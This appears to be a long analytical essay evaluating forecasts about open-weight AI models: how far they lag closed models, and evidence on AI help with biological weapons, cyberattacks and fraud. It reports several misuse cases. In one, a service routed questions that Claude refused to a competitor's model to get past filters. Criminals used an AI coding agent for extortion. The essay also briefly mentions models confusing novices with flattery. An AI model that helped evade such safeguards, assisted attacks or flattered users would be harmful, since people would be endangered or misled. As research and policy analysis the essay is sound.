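That last warning is the closest the letter comes to a testable forecast. It remains untested until a government imposes restrictions and developers either leave or stay. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) found the letter's defence of distillation surprising.

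The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Palantir. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. OpenAI seems to have signed within hours, since Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), dated the same day, listed it among 32 signatories. Google signed over the weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Apple or Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, leaving it alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google still depend on.

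The signatories also had commercial interests. Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. Many later signatories, such as Uber and Zoom, mainly use AI in their own products and would benefit from cheaper models. A list of 270 companies is good evidence that businesses want open weights, but weak evidence about whether open weights are safe.

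In the reply that Anthropic published, Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He objected that the letter assumes defenders gain more than attackers, and cited Operation Warp Speed, the accelerated American Covid-19 vaccine programme, as evidence that defence against a virus is slow even in the best case.

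The signatories wrote that open models "allow" people to find flaws and develop safeguards, not that defenders necessarily come out ahead, so their claim was more careful than Amodei's summary of it. But their argument still needs something close to the assumption he attacked, because releasing a model would make things worse if it helped attackers much more than defenders. The only attacks they discussed were cyberattacks, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it. The argument is much weaker for biology, because nobody can vaccinate a population overnight. The tests Amodei wants before release can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but they are much less able to show how quickly hospitals and vaccine makers would respond.

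## Would open models keep up with closed ones?

A short lag between closed and open models supports both camps' arguments. If open models trail by only a few months, customers who dislike a closed model's price or terms can switch and lose little, which is the competition openness advocates want. A short lag also gives defenders less time to prepare, which worries restriction advocates.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, shares that worry in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported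 in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also had strong abilities of this kind, so restricting access to Mythos Preview had given defenders only that long to prepare.

### Three forecasts

Sernau's Google memo and LeCun's posts predicted that open models would catch up with closed ones and pass them. A milder prediction is that all models will hit the same ceiling, leaving open and closed ones much alike. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, calls that a popular prediction and rejects it in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, made the boldest prediction in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, working from a chart of the lag between open and closed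 models.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected open models to fade. His June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" treated algorithmic secrets and model weights as an AI company's most valuable assets. He thought that if American companies guarded both, their advantage in computing power would become a lasting national lead. Much of his policy programme, including far tighter security at the companies, depended on this prediction.

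Lambert's own forecast lies between the two. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), he put the gap at about six months and said it was holding steady. He thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future, because closed companies keep reaching new and more valuable abilities while open developers copy the previous ones.

He was surprised that the gap had not grown, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far more computing power, purchased data and user feedback than any open developer. He tentatively suggested that performance rises with the logarithm of computing power. Each equal gain then requires multiplying computing power by the same factor, so a rival with a tenth of the resources may be only a step behind.

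In an extreme case from the research group Epoch AI's data, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with roughly 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a closed model that xAI had released half a year earlier. The two score almost the same on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but only a huge error would change the conclusion that Kimi K2.5 used far less computing power. Distillation may also help open developers keep up, though Lambert expects it to matter less as more of a model's training consists of learning from its own attempts at tasks.

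### How to measure the lag

Researchers measure the lag by finding the first closed model that reached an open model's score and counting the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model by then was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368.

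The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops. An estimate made on a release day therefore understates the typical lag. This probably explains some of the excitement Lambert sees every four to six months, when a new open model prompts claims that the gap has never been smaller.

The method also measures only how long open models took in the past to reach a level that closed models had already passed. Nobody knows yet how long they will take to reach Fable 5.2's 368, which someone preparing for a new danger would most like to know.

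The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. In 2025 Epoch AI counted an open model as level with a closed one if its score was not statistically significantly lower. By that rule DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, even though it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. For a later estimate, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of those recalculations. Under this rule the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months, compared with six months if the open model had to have the higher score.

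### The estimates

In November 2024 Epoch AI's Ben Cottier told TIME that the best open model was about a year behind closed models. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Open models seem to have made up about nine months within a year and then fallen slightly further behind.

Much of the apparent gain seems to come from a change of method. The October 2025 figure is an average that goes back to January 2023, so it includes the period in which Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of a year. The lag for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, also depends on the method. TIME noted that it matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out. Raschka puts it just 71 days behind the closed frontier on its release. On Epoch AI's index, it was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini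 that September. The 16 months measure how long GPT-4 went without an open equal, while the other two comparisons measure how recently closed models had reached Llama's level.

The rise from three months to four probably means little, because the October estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, do see a trend, with the time open models take to catch up halving in each era. They write for SemiAnalysis, the newsletter that published the Google memo. They divide language model history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. In each era a closed company jumps ahead, and then open developers work out what it did. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning era, and 4.8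 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the agent era.

The halving in catch-up time is based on only three eras, and it depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about two weeks after Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2 scored higher on the team's own tests. Open models took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

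Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more optimistic. Its first finding is that open models "caught up" on capability and price, although in September 2026 the four best models on the index it cites were all closed. The evaluator METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time. From METR's work, Mozilla estimated that open models lag by 4.4 months, and found that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla doesn't make that forecast, and thinks the gap resets with every release cycle.

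Tests of particular skills usually give longer lags. AISI ran GLM-5.2 on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and found it comparable to the best closed models from four months earlier. In AISI's test of a whole attack on a simulated company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a similar result for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

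| Estimate | Published | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, in TIME | November 2024 | Best open and closed models | About a year |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
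| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 6 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

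The questions in a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train on tasks that closely resemble them. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for. Researchers who compared 17 benchmarks in 2026 found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Both gaps were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

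That contradicts the trend that Cloutier and colleagues report. It also suggests that general indexes, which consist mostly of public tests, understate the lag. The lag measured on private tests may be somewhat too long, though. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of these companies run the models slightly badly. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private tests, a set of difficult mathematics problems, which could make closed models look better than they are. The researchers let an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, make most of the decisions about which data points to keep, though they overruled it in places.

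Lambert suspects that the gap in everyday use is wider than the gap in scores. He thinks closed models have generally been more robust than open models with similar scores, and an average can hide one very bad result. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on tests that Cloutier and colleagues had picked themselves, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around its models. That software helps customers, but it is little evidence of how good the weights are.

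A public index and a test of a single skill can give very different lags for the same model. On *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind closed models, the tracker's smallest lag on record. AISI found it five months behind on short cybersecurity tasks. In a simulated network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time at cyber tasks. A restriction advocate worried about cyberattacks and an openness advocate who wants a cheap writing assistant could therefore both be right about the lag that matters to them.

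A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability, because models released a few months apart can differ greatly when closed models are improving quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 lagged by four to seven months, but warned that this result did not predict whether open models would match the jump that closed models had made in April 2026.

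All of these estimates leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, and Epoch AI thinks its estimate is too low for the same reason. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Open models took 14 months to match GPT-4 after its release, or about 21 months counted from the end of its training. Open developers also take time to release their models, which would offset part of that difference. The public lag is the right measure for a customer choosing between products, but a comparison of who has the most powerful AI should also count the time before release.

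### How the forecasts have done

Dborin's forecast failed. On 3 December 2026, the day he had named, the best open model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. Sernau's claim that open models would eclipse OpenAI's had no deadline and remains untested. Open models have at times matched closed ones on particular measures, as Llama 3.1 405B did in 2024 and Kimi K3 did in 2026. Llama stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks.

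The two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay marked the forecast about open models wrong, the only one of eight to get that grade. It cited as evidence that DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max were about three to six months behind the closed frontier and much cheaper. Qwen 3.7 Max may not be an open model, since Epoch AI's data list the earlier Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max as closed, but DeepSeek V4 alone is enough to support the grade.

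The scorecard predicted that this verdict would be its most controversial and gave the best argument against it. On a narrow reading, Aschenbrenner meant that the best models would stay closed, and they have. The scorecard graded the broader reading because the essay's proposals depend on it. Protecting the leading companies' secrets does much less to preserve a country's lead if a nearly equal model is free to download a few months later.

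A reader objected that investors were still investing heavily in the closed companies, so they must think those companies have a lasting advantage. The author replied that open models had plainly not faded, but accepted that someone could reasonably think the question of a lasting advantage was still open. The author said the grade would change if open models lagged by more than about 18 months for two generations in a row. No estimate since 2024 has come close to that. So far, the forecast that open models would fade has not been borne out, while the narrower claim that the best models would stay closed has.

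Lambert's forecast that open models would keep lagging has held up, but only for ten months. It is harder to tell whether the lag is six to nine months, as he estimates. Raschka's estimate of three months is below that range, estimates from the private benchmarks extend slightly above it, and Lambert distrusts indexes in general but offers no other measure.

In mid-2026 he forecast, against the recent record, that American closed companies would "clearly draw ahead". Customers increasingly use AI agents for real work, and he thought closed companies could train on what those customers do. He also expected Chinese open-weight developers to run short of money, as early as later that year, and to release weaker models three to nine months after that. In August, after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, he admitted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that he had been asking himself "how do they keep doing this".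 If the money did run short at the end of 2026, the weaker models should appear by about September 2027. Lambert gave an earliest date for the shortage but no latest one, so there is no date by which the forecast would have failed.

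## Biological weapons

The forecast that open weights will lead to a biological attack is correct only if four claims are true: AI models contain enough knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon, untrained people do better at the work with a model than with the internet alone, someone with this help will attempt an attack, and open weights give that person something that closed models and older tools would not. The evidence for some of these claims is much better than for others.

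### What the models know

The best models were already getting nearly perfect scores on tests of textbook biology in 2023, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts. That wasn't very alarming, because textbooks don't teach people how to handle a pipette or rescue a failed experiment. In spring 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, published the harder Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions are mostly about why an experiment went wrong and what to do next, which virologists usually learn in the lab.

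OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, and METR (2026) notes that the experts were answering questions in their own specialties. The score shocked Jasper Götting of SecureBio. He came to think that people call this kind of knowledge "tacit" because they need years of experience to connect so many scattered facts and hold them in mind, whereas a model doesn't. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at giving troubleshooting advice on laboratory experiments.

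Models are much less reliable when they have to plan a whole piece of work. Molecular cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and copy them inside cells, is a routine technique. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, a benchmark published in October 2026, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 27% of the tasks that required a complete protocol. It had ten attempts at each of these 50 tasks and never solved 14 of them. The model often failed because it skipped a check that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely make, and rarely because it lacked basic knowledge.

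A novice probably won't spot the missing check in such a plan, though an expert probably will. The evidence therefore supports the claim that models contain the relevant information, but a novice can't yet rely on a model to combine it into a plan that works.

### Uplift on paper

Two studies in January 2024 added the internet-only group that Gopal and colleagues' experiment had lacked.

RAND, an American research institute, had small teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Scores were slightly lower with one of the two models and slightly higher with the other. The teams used ordinary public versions that often refused to help, so the result may not hold for a model without refusals.

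OpenAI dealt with that problem by giving its participants a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The model raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Openness advocates could reasonably cite both studies at the time, because GPT-4 was among the best models in the world and seemed to add little to a search engine.

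By 2025, written tests were giving very different results. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI and the internet as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI had also confirmed in a laboratory that such protocols could work.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported a similar gain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Their first group was ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, who answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The second was 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, who typically did one long computing task each, with or without AI. The most involved task allowed up to 13 hours.

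Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the eight sets of tasks had expert scores, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The fourfold gain also started from a very low base. Accuracy rose from roughly 5% without AI to 17% with it, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical newsletter post about the study, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices asked poor questions or ignored good answers. Novices could therefore score higher by using the models more skillfully, even if the models didn't improve.

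### Uplift in the laboratory

Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying one out. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot in which ten employees who had never done laboratory work had to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Some had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. The group with AI did slightly better, but with ten people the difference could easily be chance.

The best evidence comes from a much larger trial by Active Site, a research organisation. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. One group could use the internet, and the other could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic,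 Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The researchers used harmless materials for five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had goals but no instructions, and they could not ask another person for help. They also had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: keeping cells alive, cloning DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is too small to be meaningful, since two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

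Some other measures favoured AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner on average than the internet group, of whom 55.3% succeeded. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but it makes a fivefold gain like AISI's very unlikely for hands-on work with those models.

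Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The result surprised most of the experts and skilled forecasters who had tried to predict it, but it does not show that laboratory skill is a permanent barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing any work by hand. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with AI as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces, of which only some were right. Only 29 ended up using both the right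 pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

Only 29 of the 56 people made the right choices, and 12 of those 29 succeeded, which suggests that about 41% could do the hands-on part, rather than a fifth. The models had often given wrong advice on the choice, which is a purely computational problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. It probably would, though perhaps less than the 41% suggests, because the people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been the more careful workers. In the cloning benchmark of October 2026, better models still made serious errors over a whole protocol.

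*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience was never much of a defence, because the simplest route to causing harm requires only foundational skills. The Active Site trial partly supports this, since five untrained people completed the core tasks with only the internet to help them. Their success is a worry for biosecurity in general, but they did not use AI.

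METR is unsure whether trials like this overstate or understate how much AI helps in real life. For example, two in five participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined it. The study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies launched four new leading models while it was running. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with a 2026 model.

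Nobody seems to have published a trial with experts either, which may be the bigger omission. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the novice trial, argues that uplift to experts matters more and will come first. Most of the biosecurity specialists Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. When Google and Anthropic asked people to plan biological attacks with recent models, the models generally made experts faster but confused novices with flattery and vague advice.

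Anthropic's 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted to trusted users, includes the closest thing to a trial of experts using current AI. Biologists with doctorate-level training wrote plans for a catastrophic attack, which scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. None of the plans was fully workable.

| Study | Published | Participants | Work | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
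|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | January 2024 | Small teams | Planning an attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | January 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written questions | Small gains, not significant |
| AISI | 2025 | Non-experts | Writing a protocol | Almost five times as likely to be feasible |
| Los Alamos | 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory | Slightly better, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
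| Hong and colleagues | February 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory, eight weeks | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Biologists | Planning an attack | 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 |

The evidence partly supports the claim that novices do better with a model. Since 2025, AI has given them a large advantage in tasks done on a computer. In laboratory work, the models tested so far have given them a modest advantage at most.

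### Whether anyone has tried

Nobody had carried out an AI-assisted biological attack by February 2026, when Transformer reviewed the evidence. That means little, because biological attacks of any kind are rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University estimated that there have ever been fewer than a couple of dozen. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year.

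Openness advocates can read the absence of a mass-casualty biological attack so far as a sign that knowledge was never the main obstacle and that very few people want to carry one out. But in an early 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that many people might want to kill on that scale but lack the ability, and that sooner or later one of them would do it if AI made it easy. Both explanations fit the record so far, and a few more years without an attack wouldn't settle which is right.

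Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. These cases are the closest thing to a documented attempt, and Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, at a military research institute. The changes would affect the virus's spread and its ability to escape the immune system. The request came through a service that let dozens of life scientists use American models in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the service could send it to a competitor's model. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

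Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over weeks of planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters limited this person to two of its weakest models, which helped mainly with data analysis and study design. Filters did not stop the other three projects. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to understand how to weaken the virus, which is also useful for making vaccines. The last two researchers were working on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes, and one asked Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports.

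Anthropic doesn't assert that any of these people meant harm, and wrote that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The 2023 warnings were chiefly about amateurs who would gain a scientist's abilities from a model, but the people in these cases were already working scientists. The claim that someone will use AI to attempt an attack remains untested.

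Both sides of the debate can cite these cases. Supporters of open weights can point out that all five people used a closed model, that three got the help they wanted, and that the banned service was running again within about a week. Supporters of restrictions can answer that these cases, like that of the Yemeni rocket group, came to light only because Anthropic could see the conversations, and that its filters forced the bird flu researcher to use much weaker models.

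The restriction advocates have the stronger case on detection. The two sides are much more evenly matched on prevention, because a refusal achieves little if the user's software can send the question to a more permissive model. Anthropic doesn't say whether the models that received the refused questions had open weights. It concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is to vet the users, a conclusion that also favors its business of selling supervised access.

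### What open weights add

Open-weight models are now at least as capable in general as the closed models in the Active Site and Zhang trials, which were the best models of mid-2025. Recent estimates all put the lag between open-weight and closed models at ten months or less.

Whether this raises the risk depends on what the same person could have got from a closed model. In 2025 they could apparently get almost anything. Zhang's participants used commercial models, and 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Some had experience of testing language models, so ordinary users might have found it harder. Still, an open-weight model with its refusals removed would have added very little for people who already met so few refusals.

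When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it added filters that keep the model from answering a wide range of biological research questions and send them to a weaker model instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it made these filters more precise in August, which cut the number of switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

Filters like these raise the marginal risk of open weights even if the open models don't change. Restriction advocates seldom make this point, perhaps because it implies that their warnings were premature in 2023, when closed models were easy to trick.

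Distillation could also narrow the gap in dangerous abilities. Anthropic reports that in its own research, a model trained on a stronger model's answers could gain biological abilities even when few of those answers were about biology, and that the stronger model's safeguards did not carry over. The company has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, but the finding is plausible because better general reasoning also helps with biology.

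Most biological design tools, which predict the shapes of proteins or the effects of mutations, already have public code and no safeguards. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the tools with more potential for misuse were no less accessible than harmless ones. The tools currently require an expert user, but Richard Moulange of the Centre expects AI agents to operate them for people within a few years. A rule covering only the weights of language models would not restrict the design tools, but it could limit who has an AI agent able to run them.

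Open-weight developers have published little evidence about biological risk. By early 2026 DeepSeek had apparently released no results of tests for biological threats. In its Llama 4 documentation, Meta mentions a trial of how much the models help novices but gives no figures. OpenAI did more in 2025, when it fine-tuned a copy of gpt-oss for dangerous biology before release and published the results.

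The timing of laboratory trials matters more for open-weight developers than for closed ones. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between, but acknowledges that this plan doesn't work for irreversible releases. An open-weight model would therefore need its trial before release, and the Active Site trial took eight weeks after more than a year of preparation.

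The claim that open weights give novices extra help is untested, because no trial has had some novices use a safeguarded closed model, others an open-weight model without its refusals, and others only the internet. Active Site's trial came closest, because its participants used models with the companies' safety filters switched off. Its results show roughly what an unprotected model of mid-2025 could do for a novice, but it had no group with the filters on.

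### The forecasts of 2023

Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that, without guardrails, there was "a substantial risk" that AI systems could "fill in all the missing pieces" of a biological attack within two to three years. The three-year limit passed in July 2026. The two quoted phrases have not proved equally accurate, although people who cite the forecast usually call it simply right or wrong.

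Amodei's prediction of a "substantial risk" was borne out. By the end of 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that the abilities of its strongest models in biology and cybersecurity carried "a substantial risk of uplift". Both companies were judging their own products, and Amodei runs Anthropic, so its agreement with him is weak evidence. AISI has no product to sell, and its results also support the prediction.

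*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI was already meaningfully raising the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or would do so within two to three years. Because the survey combined these two answers, some of the 70% may be repeating Amodei's 2023 forecast with a later date.

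This verdict is generous because the phrase is easy to satisfy. A risk can count as substantial even if the event never happens, as long as careful testers could not rule it out.

The published evidence does not support the claim that AI could "fill in all the missing pieces". In 2025, novices with unfiltered models mostly failed at the core laboratory tasks. In 2026, expert biologists with a stronger model still didn't produce a fully workable plan. Even GPT-6 Astra, tested after Amodei's deadline, usually failed to write a complete protocol for ordinary cloning. Guardrails don't explain the failed prediction, because Active Site had turned the filters off.

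The best argument that Amodei's prediction came true is in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that cites research in which leading models accurately guided a user through recovering live poliovirus from manufactured DNA. If "missing pieces" means only correct guidance, Amodei was right, and early. But he also predicted that this would enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks, and for that they have to be able to act on the guidance. A laboratory trial with the models of summer 2026 could still change the verdict. Newer models have stopped making certain cloning errors, so the trial would probably show more uplift than the 2025 trial did, though probably not enough for most novices to finish.

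Gopal and colleagues forecast that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents. Developers have since released models far more capable than Llama 2. The closest evidence counts against the forecast for models up to the level of mid-2025, since unfiltered closed models of that level barely helped novices complete the core tasks in a trial. The forecast is untested beyond that level, and it sets no deadline or capability threshold, so its failure for one model doesn't rule it out for the next. Repeating the trial with a current open-weight model would test the forecast directly for the first time. METR says that adding another model is fairly cheap once researchers have recruited the participants.

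## Cyberattacks and fraud

Forecasts about fraud and hacking should be easier to check than forecasts about biological attacks, because fraud and hacking happen every day, while biological attacks are so rare that a few years without one prove little. In June 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley warned that criminals could use Meta's leaked LLaMA model for spam, fraud and malware. In its strongest form, the warning is that open models would lead to these crimes on a mass scale.

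A rise in AI-assisted crime would not be enough to show that open-weight models had increased cyberattacks and fraud, because the criminals might be using closed models. Even proof that they used open models would leave the marginal risk unclear, since they might have done the same harm with closed models or other tools.

### What investigators can see

Most of the evidence comes from reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on people they have caught misusing Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, so nearly every case involves a closed model. As with biological weapons, misuse of downloaded models mostly stays hidden.

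A case in Anthropic's September 2026 report shows the limits of a company's oversight. Someone who was probably an independent consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the engineering, but the finished system runs on local models in Mali, so the ban did not stop it.

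Outside investigators can fill some of the gap by studying the attackers' tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a zero-day, a software flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about. Google warned the vendor and may have stopped the attack before it began. The style of the attackers' code convinced Google that an AI model had helped write it. Google didn't think the model was Gemini, but didn't name another.

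The companies' cases aren't representative either. Anthropic picked the most notable ones and warns that they aren't typical. The number of cases can also rise because a company has more customers or looks harder, even if crime stays the same.

### The growth of AI-assisted crime

AI-assisted crime has almost certainly grown, though company reports can't show by how much. OpenAI broke up more than 40 malicious networks between early 2024 and October 2025, according to Scripps News. OpenAI's investigators mostly found people using ChatGPT to do familiar things more efficiently, often alongside Claude or DeepSeek.

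HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* covers a 2025 campaign in which criminals used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to extort at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. Anthropic thought at the time that criminals were probably using all the leading models in similar ways. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first use in live operations of malware that uses AI to change its behaviour as it runs.

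By September 2026 small groups were running campaigns that Anthropic thought would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. One French-speaking activist attacked 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations included two undergraduates. Most of their methods were old, such as using stolen passwords and attacking unpatched systems. AI had replaced much of the labour, though people still chose the targets and decided how to profit from what they stole.

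The closest figure to an attack rate covers state-affiliated groups rather than ordinary criminals. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and malware development. The increase might also have other causes, such as larger budgets or new orders.

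| Case | Source | Model | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | HSToday | Claude (closed) | At least 17 organisations |
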